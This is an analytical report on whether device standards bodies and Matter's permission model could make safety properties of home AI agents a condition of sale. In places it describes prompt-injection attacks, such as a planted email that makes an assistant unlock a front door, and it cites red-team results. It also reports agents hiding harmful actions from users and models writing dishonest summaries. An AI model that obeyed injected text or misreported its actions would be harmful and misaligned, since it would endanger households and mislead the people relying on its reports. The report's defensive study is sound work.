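# Consumer device standards organizations as a way to set AI safety requirements

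## How device standards are made, and the argument for using them

A technical standard is a published set of requirements that people can check a product or an organisation against. Standards specify the shape of plugs, the radio bands phones use, how hot a toaster's casing may get and what sort of password a webcam may ship with. Most are formally voluntary, but they gain force when a law refers to them, a retailer insists on them, or a product that ignores them doesn't work with other products. The organisations that write standards, called standards bodies, follow agreed procedures for drafting and voting.

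Some consumer devices now run AI agents or carry out their commands. An embedded agent is an AI system, on the device or in the cloud behind it, that chooses and carries out actions through devices or accounts. Examples include an assistant in a speaker that unlocks the front door, or one in a phone that reads a message and then pays a bill. Standards bodies might be able to make safety properties of such agents a condition of selling the device. A safety property is a statement about what an agent will or will not do, or what people can stop it from doing, that must hold in everyday use and not only in a demonstration. Whether this could work depends a good deal on how requirements get into standards.

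### Formal bodies and industry alliances

States recognize formal standards bodies. Countries are members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical goods, and each joins through one national body, such as Britain's BSI. A World Trade Organization agreement gives international standards a special status (ISO/IEC, 2026). Governments are supposed to base their product rules on these standards.

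Europe has three formal standards bodies of its own: CEN for most goods, CENELEC for electrical ones, and ETSI for telecommunications and connected devices. Their main product, the European Standard, binds national standards bodies more tightly than an international standard does. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), every national member must publish it as an identical national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. While a European Standard is being prepared, members also accept a "standstill", a duty not to publish national standards that would conflict with it. Afterwards, they may not add requirements of their own within its scope. National bodies can therefore neither weaken its requirements nor exceed them, so a European Standard with weak safety requirements blocks stricter national standards on the same points.

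An industry alliance belongs to the companies that pay for it. The most important one for the home is the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which writes Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together. It had more than 900 members in June 2026, according to its *ADT and Telink Join the Alliance Board* (2026), and executives from 35 organisations sat on its board, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei and Samsung. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), best known to consumers for the standards behind Wi-Fi, doesn't fit this description well because it is a professional society, and in many of its projects individual engineers vote in their own names.

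### From proposal to publication

Suppose a national body wants a standard that requires smart locks to refuse an agent's command to unlock until a person confirms it. Under the ISO/IEC directives, it submits a new work item proposal with at least an outline of the text and a nominee for project leader. The participating members of the relevant committee (the national bodies that have signed up to do the work) then normally have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal goes ahead only if two-thirds of those voting approve it and at least four of them, or five in a larger committee, commit to providing experts.

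A working group of those experts writes the draft and sends it to the committee, which has at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment. It settles much of the substance at this stage, usually without a vote. The chair judges whether the members have reached consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Lock makers who dislike the confirmation rule can therefore hold out, and the committee's leadership must hear them and try in good faith to resolve the objection. But they have no veto, because the leadership may record their opposition and carry on. The leadership also decides, case by case, which interests count as concerned.

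The draft then goes to public enquiry, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies, including those outside the committee. According to ISO's guidance for members, each body circulates the text in its own country as widely as it can and bases its vote on the comments it receives. A consumer group or an AI safety researcher can get a comment considered at this stage only by persuading a national body to submit it. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

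A draft that passes and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise, the national bodies vote again on a final text, over six weeks and with the same two thresholds. Nobody may change the technical content at this stage.

The normal voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks (12, 8, 12 and 6), not counting the time needed to write the draft and respond to comments. A chair can shorten the first ballot to eight weeks and skip the committee stage. If the enquiry then produces no technical changes, the minimum falls to 20 weeks. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. For subjects that are still developing, a committee can instead publish a Technical Specification, which may contain requirements and needs only a two-thirds vote of the participating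 members.

### Whose votes count

The other formal bodies and IEEE follow much the same sequence but count different votes. The thresholds below come from the two rulebooks already mentioned, ETSI's directives (2026), and the IEEE Standards Association's *Standards Board Operations Manual* and *Standards Board Bylaws*.

| Body and document | Who votes | What the draft needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, International Standard | National bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour; no more than a quarter of all votes against |
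| CEN, European Standard | National bodies | 55% of votes, from countries holding 65% of the population of all countries voting |
| CENELEC, European Standard | National bodies | A simple majority of votes, and 71% of weighted votes |
| ETSI, European Standard | National bodies | 71% of weighted national votes |
| ETSI, ETSI Standard | Member organisations | 71% of weighted member votes |
| IEEE SA, IEEE standard | A ballot group formed for that standard | 75% of ballots returned and 75% approval, then 75% of the Standards Board members present |

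In CEN, a national member can only approve, disapprove or abstain at the enquiry and the final vote, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance. A country whose consumer groups and manufacturers disagree must still choose a single answer for the whole country.

When the European Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a class of members called "Blue-type". A draft passes if the Blue-type members approve it, even if the full membership does not. If the full membership approves it but the Blue-type members do not, the Technical Board discusses the matter, and if there is no consensus, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. CEN's *Voting policy* traces this procedure to a 2022 EU regulation on standardisation.

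Unlike the other standards organizations, ETSI lets companies join directly. Any four members can propose a standard if the relevant group agrees, and members' representatives draft most of the texts, according to ETSI's *Standards making process*. The approval process depends on the type of document. A Technical Specification needs only the approval of the committee that wrote it. An ETSI Standard goes to a weighted vote of the whole membership, with the weights listed in the same annex as members' budget contributions. A European Standard goes to the national bodies for a 60-day vote. A few European stakeholder organisations with a special status under EU law, including consumer representatives, may comment on the draft but cannot vote. If the Commission has asked for the standard, only bodies from the European Economic Area take part, and the list in ETSI's *NSOs Guide* includes neither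 Britain nor Switzerland. The same sentence about unlocking doors could therefore appear in an ETSI document after approval by one committee, or only after a vote of some thirty countries.

IEEE forms a new ballot group for each standard. Members of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) can join, and so can anyone who pays a fee for that ballot, provided they declare their employer and any other sponsor. Depending on the project, the voters are individuals or organisations. No single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. If the Standards Board finds that one party dominates, the default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with that party as one vote. Members of the public can comment for 60 days, but commenting does not give them a vote. A commenter who thinks the final requirement is too weak cannot appeal on those grounds,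 because IEEE SA hears only procedural appeals.

Companies join the Connectivity Standards Alliance by paying for one of several membership tiers, and countries have no vote. The top tier includes a seat on the board, the middle tier lets a company take part in the drafting groups, and the lower tiers offer little more than the right to use the finished specification and certify products. When the chip maker Telink joined the board in 2026, its chief executive spoke of "upgrading our membership".

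High approval thresholds let a minority block a strict rule as easily as a bad one. In an IEEE ballot, producers who hold a third of the ballot group cannot pass a draft by themselves, but if they all vote against it, with comments, approval reaches only about 67% and the draft fails. Countries with a little over 35% of the voting population can block a draft in CEN, as can members with a little over 29% of the weight in an ETSI Standard vote. These rules make blocking possible, but whether anyone does block safety requirements depends on who fills the seats, which the rules only partly control.

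### Checking the product

A published standard has no effect until someone checks whether products meet it. This check is called conformity assessment, and for consumer goods it takes two main forms.

Under self-declaration, the maker itself tests the device or documents the design, keeps the records and signs a statement that the product complies. The authorities may ask for the records later, or buy the product in a shop and test it themselves. Most consumer electronics in the EU reach the market this way. Self-declaration is cheap, and a maker can repeat it whenever the software changes, but it relies on the maker's competence and honesty, and on a real chance that the authorities will check.

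In third-party testing, an independent laboratory tests a device before sale, and a certification body issues a certificate based on the results. This catches more mistakes and some dishonesty, but it takes time and money, and the maker usually pays. Software adds a further difficulty, because the laboratory examines a sample with one version installed and the customer may be using another version a month later.

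Either route would work for the imaginary lock. The tester sends an unlock command through the interface the agent uses, withholds the confirmation, and checks whether the bolt moves. A clause such as "the agent shall act in the interests of the household" would be much harder to test, because two competent laboratories could examine the same product, disagree, and have no way to settle who was right.

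In June 2026 the Connectivity Standards Alliance released version 1.1 of its product security programme, which added routes for independent testing and extended certification from single devices to whole systems, including apps, gateways and remote processes. Certifying whole systems is a useful precedent for embedded agents, because the model behind a smart speaker often runs on a remote server.

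### The case for standards as a tool of AI governance

In 2019 Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Standards for AI Governance*, a starting point for much of the later discussion of using standards to steer AI. Cihon argued that AI raises problems no country can handle alone, and that existing international standards bodies could help address them. He argued that standards could spread good safety practices between laboratories and help build trust between states and between researchers. By his account, ISO/IEC and IEEE were then working mostly on market efficiency and ethics and had left important safety aims uncovered, so he urged AI developers and researchers to join their committees. He focused on AI research and development and wrote little about consumer goods.

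Agarwal and Nene (2025) make a more recent version of the case in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*. Agarwal works at India's Department of Telecommunications and Nene at a defence institute in Pune. They point out that a law may require a fairness assessment of an AI system without naming the method, benchmark or tool. They propose a chain of five layers: laws; standards, which turn legal principles into requirements; assessment procedures, which give the test method for each requirement; tools and metrics; and certification. They apply the framework to fairness and to the reporting of AI incidents. They find that much is already in place for fairness, including an Indian standard for assessing and rating it, but that most jurisdictions have no legal mandates, standard procedures or certification for incident reporting.

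The framework is most useful as a checklist, since it shows how many separate documents must exist before a principle affects a product. The two case studies show gaps in this chain of documents, but they cannot show that completing it would make AI systems safer.

Governments have their own reasons to delegate this work. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge, two political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, argue that the EU faces a dilemma, because it has strong incentives to delegate detailed technical rules on AI to private bodies, but those details are too politically charged for it to give up control of them. They find that the Commission has a range of ways, hard and soft, to influence both how standards bodies operate and what they produce, but that using them may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. This complicates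 the view of standards as neutral engineering to which one can simply add safety, because a public authority that presses a committee for a stronger text takes away some of the credibility that made the committee worth using.

All of these authors write about AI in general. For consumer devices, the argument needs four premises:

1. Drafters can write some safety properties as device requirements, meaning requirements that a tester can check on a device and its interfaces without examining the AI model inside.
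2. The committees would adopt those requirements at a useful strength.
3. The resulting standard would bind the devices people buy.
4. The standard would arrive in time, and compliance would survive software updates.

If all four hold, standards bodies can make some safety properties of embedded agents a condition of sale. The main attraction is that they can do this with existing committees, laboratories and certificates. A new regulator for household AI would take years to set up, and a lock maker already knows how to read a standard and book laboratory tests.

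The lock example gives the first premise some support. Rules about confirmation, permissions, logs and off switches cover things a tester can observe from outside. Rules about an agent's judgement look far less promising, and much of the worry about AI agents concerns their judgement.

The procedures give reasons both to accept and to doubt the second premise. Manufacturers often prefer one common requirement to a dozen national ones, which gives them a reason to agree on something. But a committee that works by consensus, and in which a minority can block a standard at the ballot, will tend to agree on what its more reluctant members can accept.

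A standards body cannot make the third premise true by itself, because a firm that ignores a voluntary standard breaks no law. Pressure to comply has to come from a retailer, a platform company that admits only certified devices, or a statute. EU law, for example, presumes that a product built to certain European Standards meets the matching legal requirements.

Timing is a problem for the fourth premise. Three years is a long time in AI, and once a European Standard is published, CEN and CENELEC have to review it only once every five years. Their rules do allow for faster changes when a national member encounters a safety or health problem that needs urgent action. The members must then complete the amendment procedure within four months. A committee could use this procedure to address a dangerous flaw in a class of home assistants, but only if a suitable standard already existed.

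Meeting one premise can also make another harder to meet. An alliance of companies need not wait for national ballots, and its certification mark may help to sell products, but the members who write the rule are the firms it would constrain. A formal body involves countries and a public enquiry, which adds months. A demanding requirement takes longer to agree than a mild one, and the requirement that is easiest to test may be the least useful. All four premises therefore have to be true of the same safety property, for at least one property: a laboratory can test it, a committee will accept it without making it ineffective, devices on sale have to meet it, and it still holds after the next update.

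## Which safety properties a device standard could state

Unlike a timer, which switches an oven on at a time somebody chose, an embedded agent makes part of the decision itself. If a resident asks it to have dinner warm when the family gets home, the agent has to work out when that will be, which appliance to use and how hot to set it.

A household assistant might control a front-door lock, an oven and a shopping account, and read the family's email to track deliveries. An attacker could then send the family an email that instructs the assistant to unlock the front door. A standard could contain many rules about such an assistant, but only a few of them would stop it from obeying that email, and a laboratory could check only some of them.

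### Three problems under one name

"Safety" covers three different problems in this house. Security means keeping attackers out, whether they guess a password or plant a malicious email. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of keeping a machine safe when its control system fails, for example by making an oven stop heating if its temperature sensor breaks. The third problem is that the agent may choose a harmful action even when nobody has attacked it and nothing has broken.

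*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the third problem. In a simulated home, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, control of a robot arm and the instruction "Close the microwave" while a cat was in the door's path. When asked only about the risk, the model said that closing the door near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it.

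A rule against one of these problems may do nothing about the others. Encrypting the link between the assistant and the lock prevents a stranger from sending commands over it, but it doesn't stop the planted email from working, because the assistant reads the email and then sends the lock a properly encrypted and authorised command.

### Nine candidates and four questions

Whether a device meets a requirement must be observable at an interface, and the test result should stay the same if the maker swaps one AI model for another. Certification also requires that the test end in a pass or a fail and that a second laboratory get the same result. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a guide for people who draft documents containing such requirements, therefore covers test methods as well as requirements.

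| Property | Visible at an interface? | Same for any model? | Pass or fail? | Repeatable elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation before consequential actions | Yes | Yes, if the device enforces it | Yes, for listed actions | Yes |
| Working off switch | Yes | Yes, if it blocks the agent's commands | Yes, with a time limit | Yes |
| Safe state on failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the standard names the state | Yes |
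| Revocable access | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a time limit | Yes |
| Logs showing who ordered what | Yes | Yes, if ordinary software records the source | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Yes | No | Only against a fixed set of attacks | Only with the same set |
| Honest reports of what the agent did | Yes, by comparison with device logs | No | For a single report | Partly |
| No pursuit of goals the user did not set | Seldom | No | No | No |

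Permissions are the easiest case. A household might let the assistant lock the door but not unlock it, or cap the oven at 200°C. The tester sends a forbidden command with the assistant's credentials and checks whether the device carries it out. The test doesn't involve an AI model, so the result holds for any model. Matter, the smart-home standard, already has permission levels. Home Assistant, a popular open-source smart-home system, also has an interface that gives language models access only to the devices a household has exposed and excludes administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested agents on this system in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, but used a different interface with wider access because they wanted finer control and more autonomy for the agents. Manufacturers will have the same reasons to widen access, which is why the limit might belong in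 a standard.

A device standard could require a person to confirm consequential actions, but only if something other than the model enforces the requirement. An assistant that decides for itself when to ask permission may decide wrongly. A lock that stays bolted until a person approves doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement, provided the approval comes through a channel the assistant can't use. An assistant that can operate a phone's screen could tap "Allow" itself. The drafters also have to replace "consequential" with a list of actions, such as unlocking an outside door, heating an oven in an empty house, or paying more than a set amount.

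The off switch and revocable access raise a similar problem. An off switch that only sends the model a message asking it to stop relies on the model to obey. A standard could instead require the switch to make every device ignore the agent's commands within, say, two seconds, which a laboratory can time. Revocation goes further by cancelling the agent's credentials, so that it cannot resume after a restart. The standard also has to name a safe state for each device, because neither measure determines what an oven should do if it is already hot when the agent stops controlling it. An oven can turn off its heating element, but a lock is harder, because a locked door keeps thieves out and may also trap people in a fire.

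Logs take more design work than they appear to. The lock can record the time, the command and the account that sent it, but it would list the account as "assistant" for both a resident's spoken request and the planted email. To show where each command came from, the assistant's software has to send that information with the command, and the lock has to store it. A tester can check this by issuing the same command by voice, by schedule and by email, then comparing the three log entries.

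A device standard fits the shopping account less well. It would miss an order that goes from the assistant's servers to the retailer's without passing through any device in the home. Spending limits and confirmations are just as easy to test for these orders, but the drafters would have to include the remote service in the standard's scope.

The last three properties in the table concern the model's behaviour. To test for honest reports, a tester can compare the agent's account with the device's log. "The door is locked" is false if the bolt is open. But the rate of false reports varies so much between models that a buyer could learn little about the next model from a pass with the current one. Digital Applied (2026), drawing on a safety report by the AI company Anthropic, gives the rate of dishonest summaries in a coding test as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet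 4.6.

"No pursuit of goals the user did not set" may be the property people most want, but it is the hardest for a laboratory to test. An assistant that reorders dishwasher tablets because the box is nearly empty may be showing welcome initiative or spending money without being told to, depending on what the resident meant. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) sorts 80 benchmarks for AI agents partly by whether their safety policies set high-level goals or state verifiable rules. "Never spend more than £50 without confirmation" is a verifiable rule that covers a small part of the broader property.

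### The email and the door

The planted email is an example of prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that planted text could make a commercial assistant operate devices in a home.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. Attackers have long hidden commands in the data that websites pass to their databases, but developers can reliably stop this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the resident's request and the stranger's email. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that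 designers should put limits in ordinary software outside the model. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Two properties would stop the email from opening the door. If the assistant has no permission to unlock it, the lock rejects the command. If the lock requires confirmation, a resident gets an unexpected request to open the front door and can decline it. Confirmation is weaker, because people who approve a dozen harmless requests a day may approve a harmful one without reading it. Confirmation works better if the lock writes the message, since a compromised assistant could describe the request as a delivery.

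Many households will want their assistant to unlock the door sometimes, so a flat ban won't suit them. David C quotes a simple rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. While the assistant is dealing with a stranger's email, it would have no more power over the lock than the stranger has. This also blocks some legitimate requests, such as "let the courier in when he emails to say he's outside", which would need confirmation.

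A laboratory could test either safeguard without writing clever attacks. It would replace the model with a short program that obeys every instruction it finds, then send the email. If the door stays shut with that program in control, it should stay shut with any model. The maker would have to provide a way to swap out the model, and a standard could require this.

The other properties help less. An off switch and revocable access help after somebody notices the open door, and logs show what happened. David C recommends logging failed commands too, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack. A safe state doesn't help, because nothing has broken down. An honest report might alert the resident, but an attacker can tell the assistant to leave the unlocking out of its summary. Resistance to prompt injection would usually prevent the attack, though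 how often depends on the model and the attacker.

Permissions and confirmations would not have protected the cat, because they control who may order an action. A resident who says "close the microwave" without knowing the cat is inside has given a permitted order and would confirm it if asked. The same goes for "preheat the oven" when someone has left a plastic tray inside.

### How household agents have performed in tests

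Chang and colleagues provide the most detailed recent measurements of this third problem. They built 91 hazardous household scenes in a simulator, taking the hazards from safety standards and home-insurance surveys, plus 12 safe scenes for comparison. None of the hazardous tasks could be completed safely, so an agent could avoid harm only by declining. Each of twelve models that interpret images and text controlled a simulated arm in every hazardous scene, with the instruction worded three ways. The researchers used the simulator's record of where things ended up to determine whether harm had occurred. Human reviewers agreed with these judgments in 98 of 100 sampled episodes.

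When asked directly, ten of the twelve models classed more than 87% of the instructions as risky. When controlling the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon declined more than 70% of the time, and even they caused harm in 26.0% and 23.8% of episodes, respectively. The harm rate across all twelve models was 37.4%, rising to 49.7% when the instruction sounded ordinary and only the image revealed the danger. In about half of the harmful episodes, the agent never mentioned the hazard or the person, animal or object at risk.

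These tests used a simulator and ran the models at low reasoning settings, so the percentages do not predict results in a real kitchen. The tests do show that a laboratory can test an agent's choices, at least in specified scenes, and get a clear result that others can reproduce. A standard that set a maximum harm rate would also have to require success in the safe scenes, because an agent can cause little harm simply by failing at most tasks. Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 2.9% of episodes, mainly because it failed at 93.8% of the tasks.

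The certificate would also have to cover more than the model, including the instructions the maker gives it. When Chang and colleagues added a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings, the harm rate fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. A maker could undo an improvement of that size by editing a paragraph of the instructions.

Agents showed the same weakness in earlier benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 750 simulated household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. Agents rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In IS-Bench, which has 161 household scenarios containing 388 risks, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but worse at finishing their tasks.

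Results are similar for phones when the owner deliberately misuses them. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps, and several open-weight models never refused a harmful request. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks at the first step. Refusals were much more common when the agents worked through the whole task on a device. A standard would therefore need to specify the point at which refusals are counted, or two laboratories could report quite different rates for the same phone.

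Ordinary competence also matters, because an agent that misunderstands a command may open the wrong door. HomeBench, which Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used, contains about 175,000 smart-home test cases. Its hardest category mixes valid and invalid instructions for several devices. The best model in the original tests got 38% of those cases right, though the models tested are now old. There are still few direct measurements of safety in app-controlled homes. *SMH-Bench* (2026) reviews four recent smart-home benchmarks and describes only two as studying anomalies and safety.

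### How many trials a claim needs

A maker might offer a clean test record as proof that its assistant almost never does something harmful. If the assistant fails on each command with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

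To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 commands, a laboratory needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure. One test rig running a trial every ten seconds would take three and a half days. If one trial fails, the laboratory needs about 47,000 trials in total.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow many failures. A household that gives 20 commands a day gives 7,300 a year and can expect 0.73 failures in that time. A million such households can expect about 730,000. Limiting failures to one per household per century would require a rate of 1 in 730,000, and a test with no failures would then need about 2.2 million trials, or more than eight months on the same rig. Simulators and parallel testing would speed this up, but using a simulator would require a further argument about how well it matches a home.

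Existing tests are far smaller. Each model in the study by Chang and colleagues went through 273 hazardous episodes in the main run. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the failure rate in such scenes was below about 1.1%. That figure is optimistic, because three wordings of one scene are not really independent trials.

The gullible-agent test of the lock doesn't need such numbers because it checks a rule in ordinary software, which should respond the same way each time to the same command in the same state. The tester has to cover the relevant states, such as a lost connection or a low battery, but there may be only dozens of them.

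### Attackers and new models

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the trials resemble everyday use and that one result doesn't affect the next. Attackers violate both assumptions because they search for the rare input that works and then reuse it. If one email in 10,000 would open the door, random testing will rarely find it, but a burglar who finds it once can send it to a million homes.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Treating those runs as 720 independent trials would have put the failure rate below 0.42%. A researcher then used a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

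Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that a larger collection of attacks may repeat one attack many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. For a standard, the number of distinct attacks would therefore matter more than the number of runs.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an open competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, some involving home automation. They succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running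 out of attacks that worked. Participants knew more about each agent's situation than a real attacker usually would, and Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were independent, seeing no failures would still allow a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios.

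Results from one setting don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of succeeding, that figure would have passed 99% by the 24th. The slower climb suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to any particular one, such as a scenario involving the front door.

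A standard could fix a set of attacks so that two laboratories would get the same result, but makers would soon train their models against that set. It could instead require new attacks for each test, but then an unchanged product might pass one test and fail the next. Gray Swan's competition takes the second approach. It ran in late 2025 and again several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

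A maker that changes the model needs 30,000 new clean trials to make the same claim, because the earlier ones were evidence about the old model. The new model may well be safer, as Opus 5 was, but the maker has to show that. A company that replaced the model behind its assistant every two months would need 180,000 clean trials a year. The check on the lock's confirmation rule would remain valid until someone changed the software that enforces it.

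## Interoperability standards: what Matter controls when an agent gives the orders

Permissions, confirmations and off switches act on the commands an assistant sends to a device. In many smart homes, Matter defines those commands. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Specification* (2022) set out the first version, a shared set of functions and commands that works over ordinary internet technology. The Alliance aims for two main releases a year. Build with Matter, its handbook for developers, lists ten versions between November 2022 and June 2026.

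### Describing a device and adding it to a home

In Matter, each device or controller on the network is a node. A node has one or more endpoints, each of which does one job and contains clusters. A cluster covers a single function, such as locking a door. It lists the values that other nodes can read (whether the bolt is out), the commands they can send (lock, unlock) and the events the device reports. A separate document, the Device Library, specifies which clusters each type of product must have. A new safety rule for locks would therefore go into the door-lock cluster, and the Device Library could make it compulsory for every Matter lock.

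To add a lock, the resident scans a code on it with a phone app. The code contains a passcode, which the app and the lock use to set up an encrypted connection. The lock then has to prove that it is certified. It presents a certificate that its maker installed at the factory, signs a random number from the app to show that it holds the matching secret key, and supplies a declaration signed by the Alliance. The app checks that the signatures lead back to an approved authority. If they don't, it can warn the resident, and some apps may let the resident continue anyway.

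The lock then receives a second certificate, valid only for this home, from the controller (the hub, speaker or app that will send it commands). Nodes whose certificates come from the same authority form a "fabric", and each node in it has its own number. A lock can belong to several fabrics at once, such as one run by Apple's software and another by Amazon's.

A lock has to prove that it is certified, but the controller needs only a valid certificate for the home. A hobbyist's program can therefore command a certified lock if the resident gives it access. Matter has a procedure for checking which company runs a fabric, but that check doesn't show which AI model is choosing the commands, or whether there is one.

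### Four levels of permission

Each device keeps an access control list, whose entries give certain nodes a level of permission over certain parts of the device. Matter.js, an open-source implementation whose files reproduce text from version 1.5.1 of the specification, defines four levels, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What it adds | On a lock |
|---|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state | Check whether the bolt is out |
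| Operate | The device's main function | Lock and unlock |
| Manage | Lasting settings | Change how soon the door relocks itself |
| Administer | The access list itself | Decide who has access, add a PIN |

According to the access control guide in the Matter software development kit (SDK), the controller that adds a device gets administer permission over it, and by default a node needs only operate permission to send commands. If a company runs its AI assistant on the hub under the hub's own identity, a door lock will accept anything from the assistant that it would accept from the hub, including a new PIN. The company's software may well restrict the assistant further, but the lock doesn't enforce those restrictions.

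### From a spoken request to the bolt

Suppose a resident says "let the courier in". A language model turns this into a structured request to unlock the front door. The platform's software applies any rules the company has set and passes the request to the controller, which opens an encrypted session with the lock and sends the unlock command. The lock checks its access list for an entry giving the controller operate permission over the door-lock cluster. Some locks also have a setting that requires a PIN with every remote command. If the checks succeed, the lock draws back the bolt and reports the event.

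The event report must include the source of the command. The lock text in Matter.js allows eleven values for the source, including a keypad, a schedule, a biometric reader and a "remote node", but none for an AI agent. For a remote command, the report must also identify the fabric and the node that sent it. If the resident taps "unlock" in the same company's app, and the app works through the same hub as the agent, the lock receives the same command from the same node, so its report doesn't show whether the agent or the resident gave the order. The report would also be the same if the planted email had prompted the agent's order.

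The existing text allows two ways to show the difference. A platform could give its assistant a separate node number, or a household could give the assistant its own PIN, since the lock reports which user's PIN came with the command. Matter has a suitable user type, "remote only", whose PIN doesn't work at the keypad, and the text suggests voice assistants as one use for it. But nothing in the lock or access-control text requires a platform to separate its assistant in this way.

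Some locks can also receive commands outside Matter. One of the eleven sources is a "proprietary remote source", such as the maker's own app or cloud service, and Matter's access list doesn't apply to those commands.

### What a household could limit now

Several of the limits below depend on features that a lock maker may leave out.

| The household's rule | Possible in version 1.5.1? | Condition or gap |
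|---|---|---|
| The assistant can check the lock but not move it | Yes | It needs its own node number |
| It can lock but not unlock | Not on an ordinary lock | Access entries cover clusters, not single commands |
| It can unlock only on weekday mornings, or only once | Yes | The lock must require a PIN for remote commands, and the assistant needs its own |
| A resident approves each unlocking | No | A PIN comes closest |
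| All remote unlocking stops | Yes | The resident's phone loses access too |
| Only the assistant loses access | Yes | It needs its own node number, or its own PIN on a lock that requires one |
| The lock's report shows what prompted the assistant | No | The report has no field for it |

A PIN does not prove that the resident confirmed a command, even if the assistant is supposed to ask for it aloud each time. The PIN passes through the assistant, which could store it and use it again without asking.

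Protection against guessing also varies a lot. A lock with this feature stops accepting codes for a while after too many wrong ones, counting those sent in remote commands as well as those entered at the keypad. The standard allows a limit of 1 to 255 wrong codes and a pause of 1 to 255 seconds. At the weakest setting, a program could try all 10,000 four-digit codes with about 39 seconds of pauses, plus the time the commands take. At the strictest, it would need more than 29 days. Either setting conforms to the standard, so a safety requirement would have to specify a minimum strength as well as the feature.

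### What would need new text

The Alliance could separate locking from unlocking with a fairly small change. Each cluster already sets the minimum permission for each command, so the lock cluster could leave locking at "operate" and raise unlocking to "manage". An assistant with operate permission could then lock the door but not unlock it. The change would be crude, because ordinary apps that now have operate permission would also lose the ability to unlock, and giving them manage permission would let them change the lock's settings as well.

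Matter has a more precise tool, but it was designed for devices that a company still manages after sale, such as a home router from an internet provider. On these "managed devices", the company can forbid individual commands, even for administrators. According to the Matter.js text, makers should use such restrictions sparingly because controllers may behave unexpectedly when they meet one. A separate section of the specification also limits their use. The restrictions apply to a whole fabric, so a ban on unlocking would affect the resident's phone as well as the assistant if both were on the same fabric.

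The standard could use an existing field, the node number, to mark commands that come from an AI agent. It could require every controller that runs an agent to send the agent's commands from a separate node number. The lock's access list could then limit that node, and the lock's reports would identify it. Matter would need a new field to show whether an order came from a resident's voice or an incoming email. Ordinary software on the platform would have to fill in that field, since a model misled by the email might mislabel the order's source. Both methods rely on the controller to label its commands accurately, so the requirement would have to cover controllers as well as locks, and testers would have to check both.

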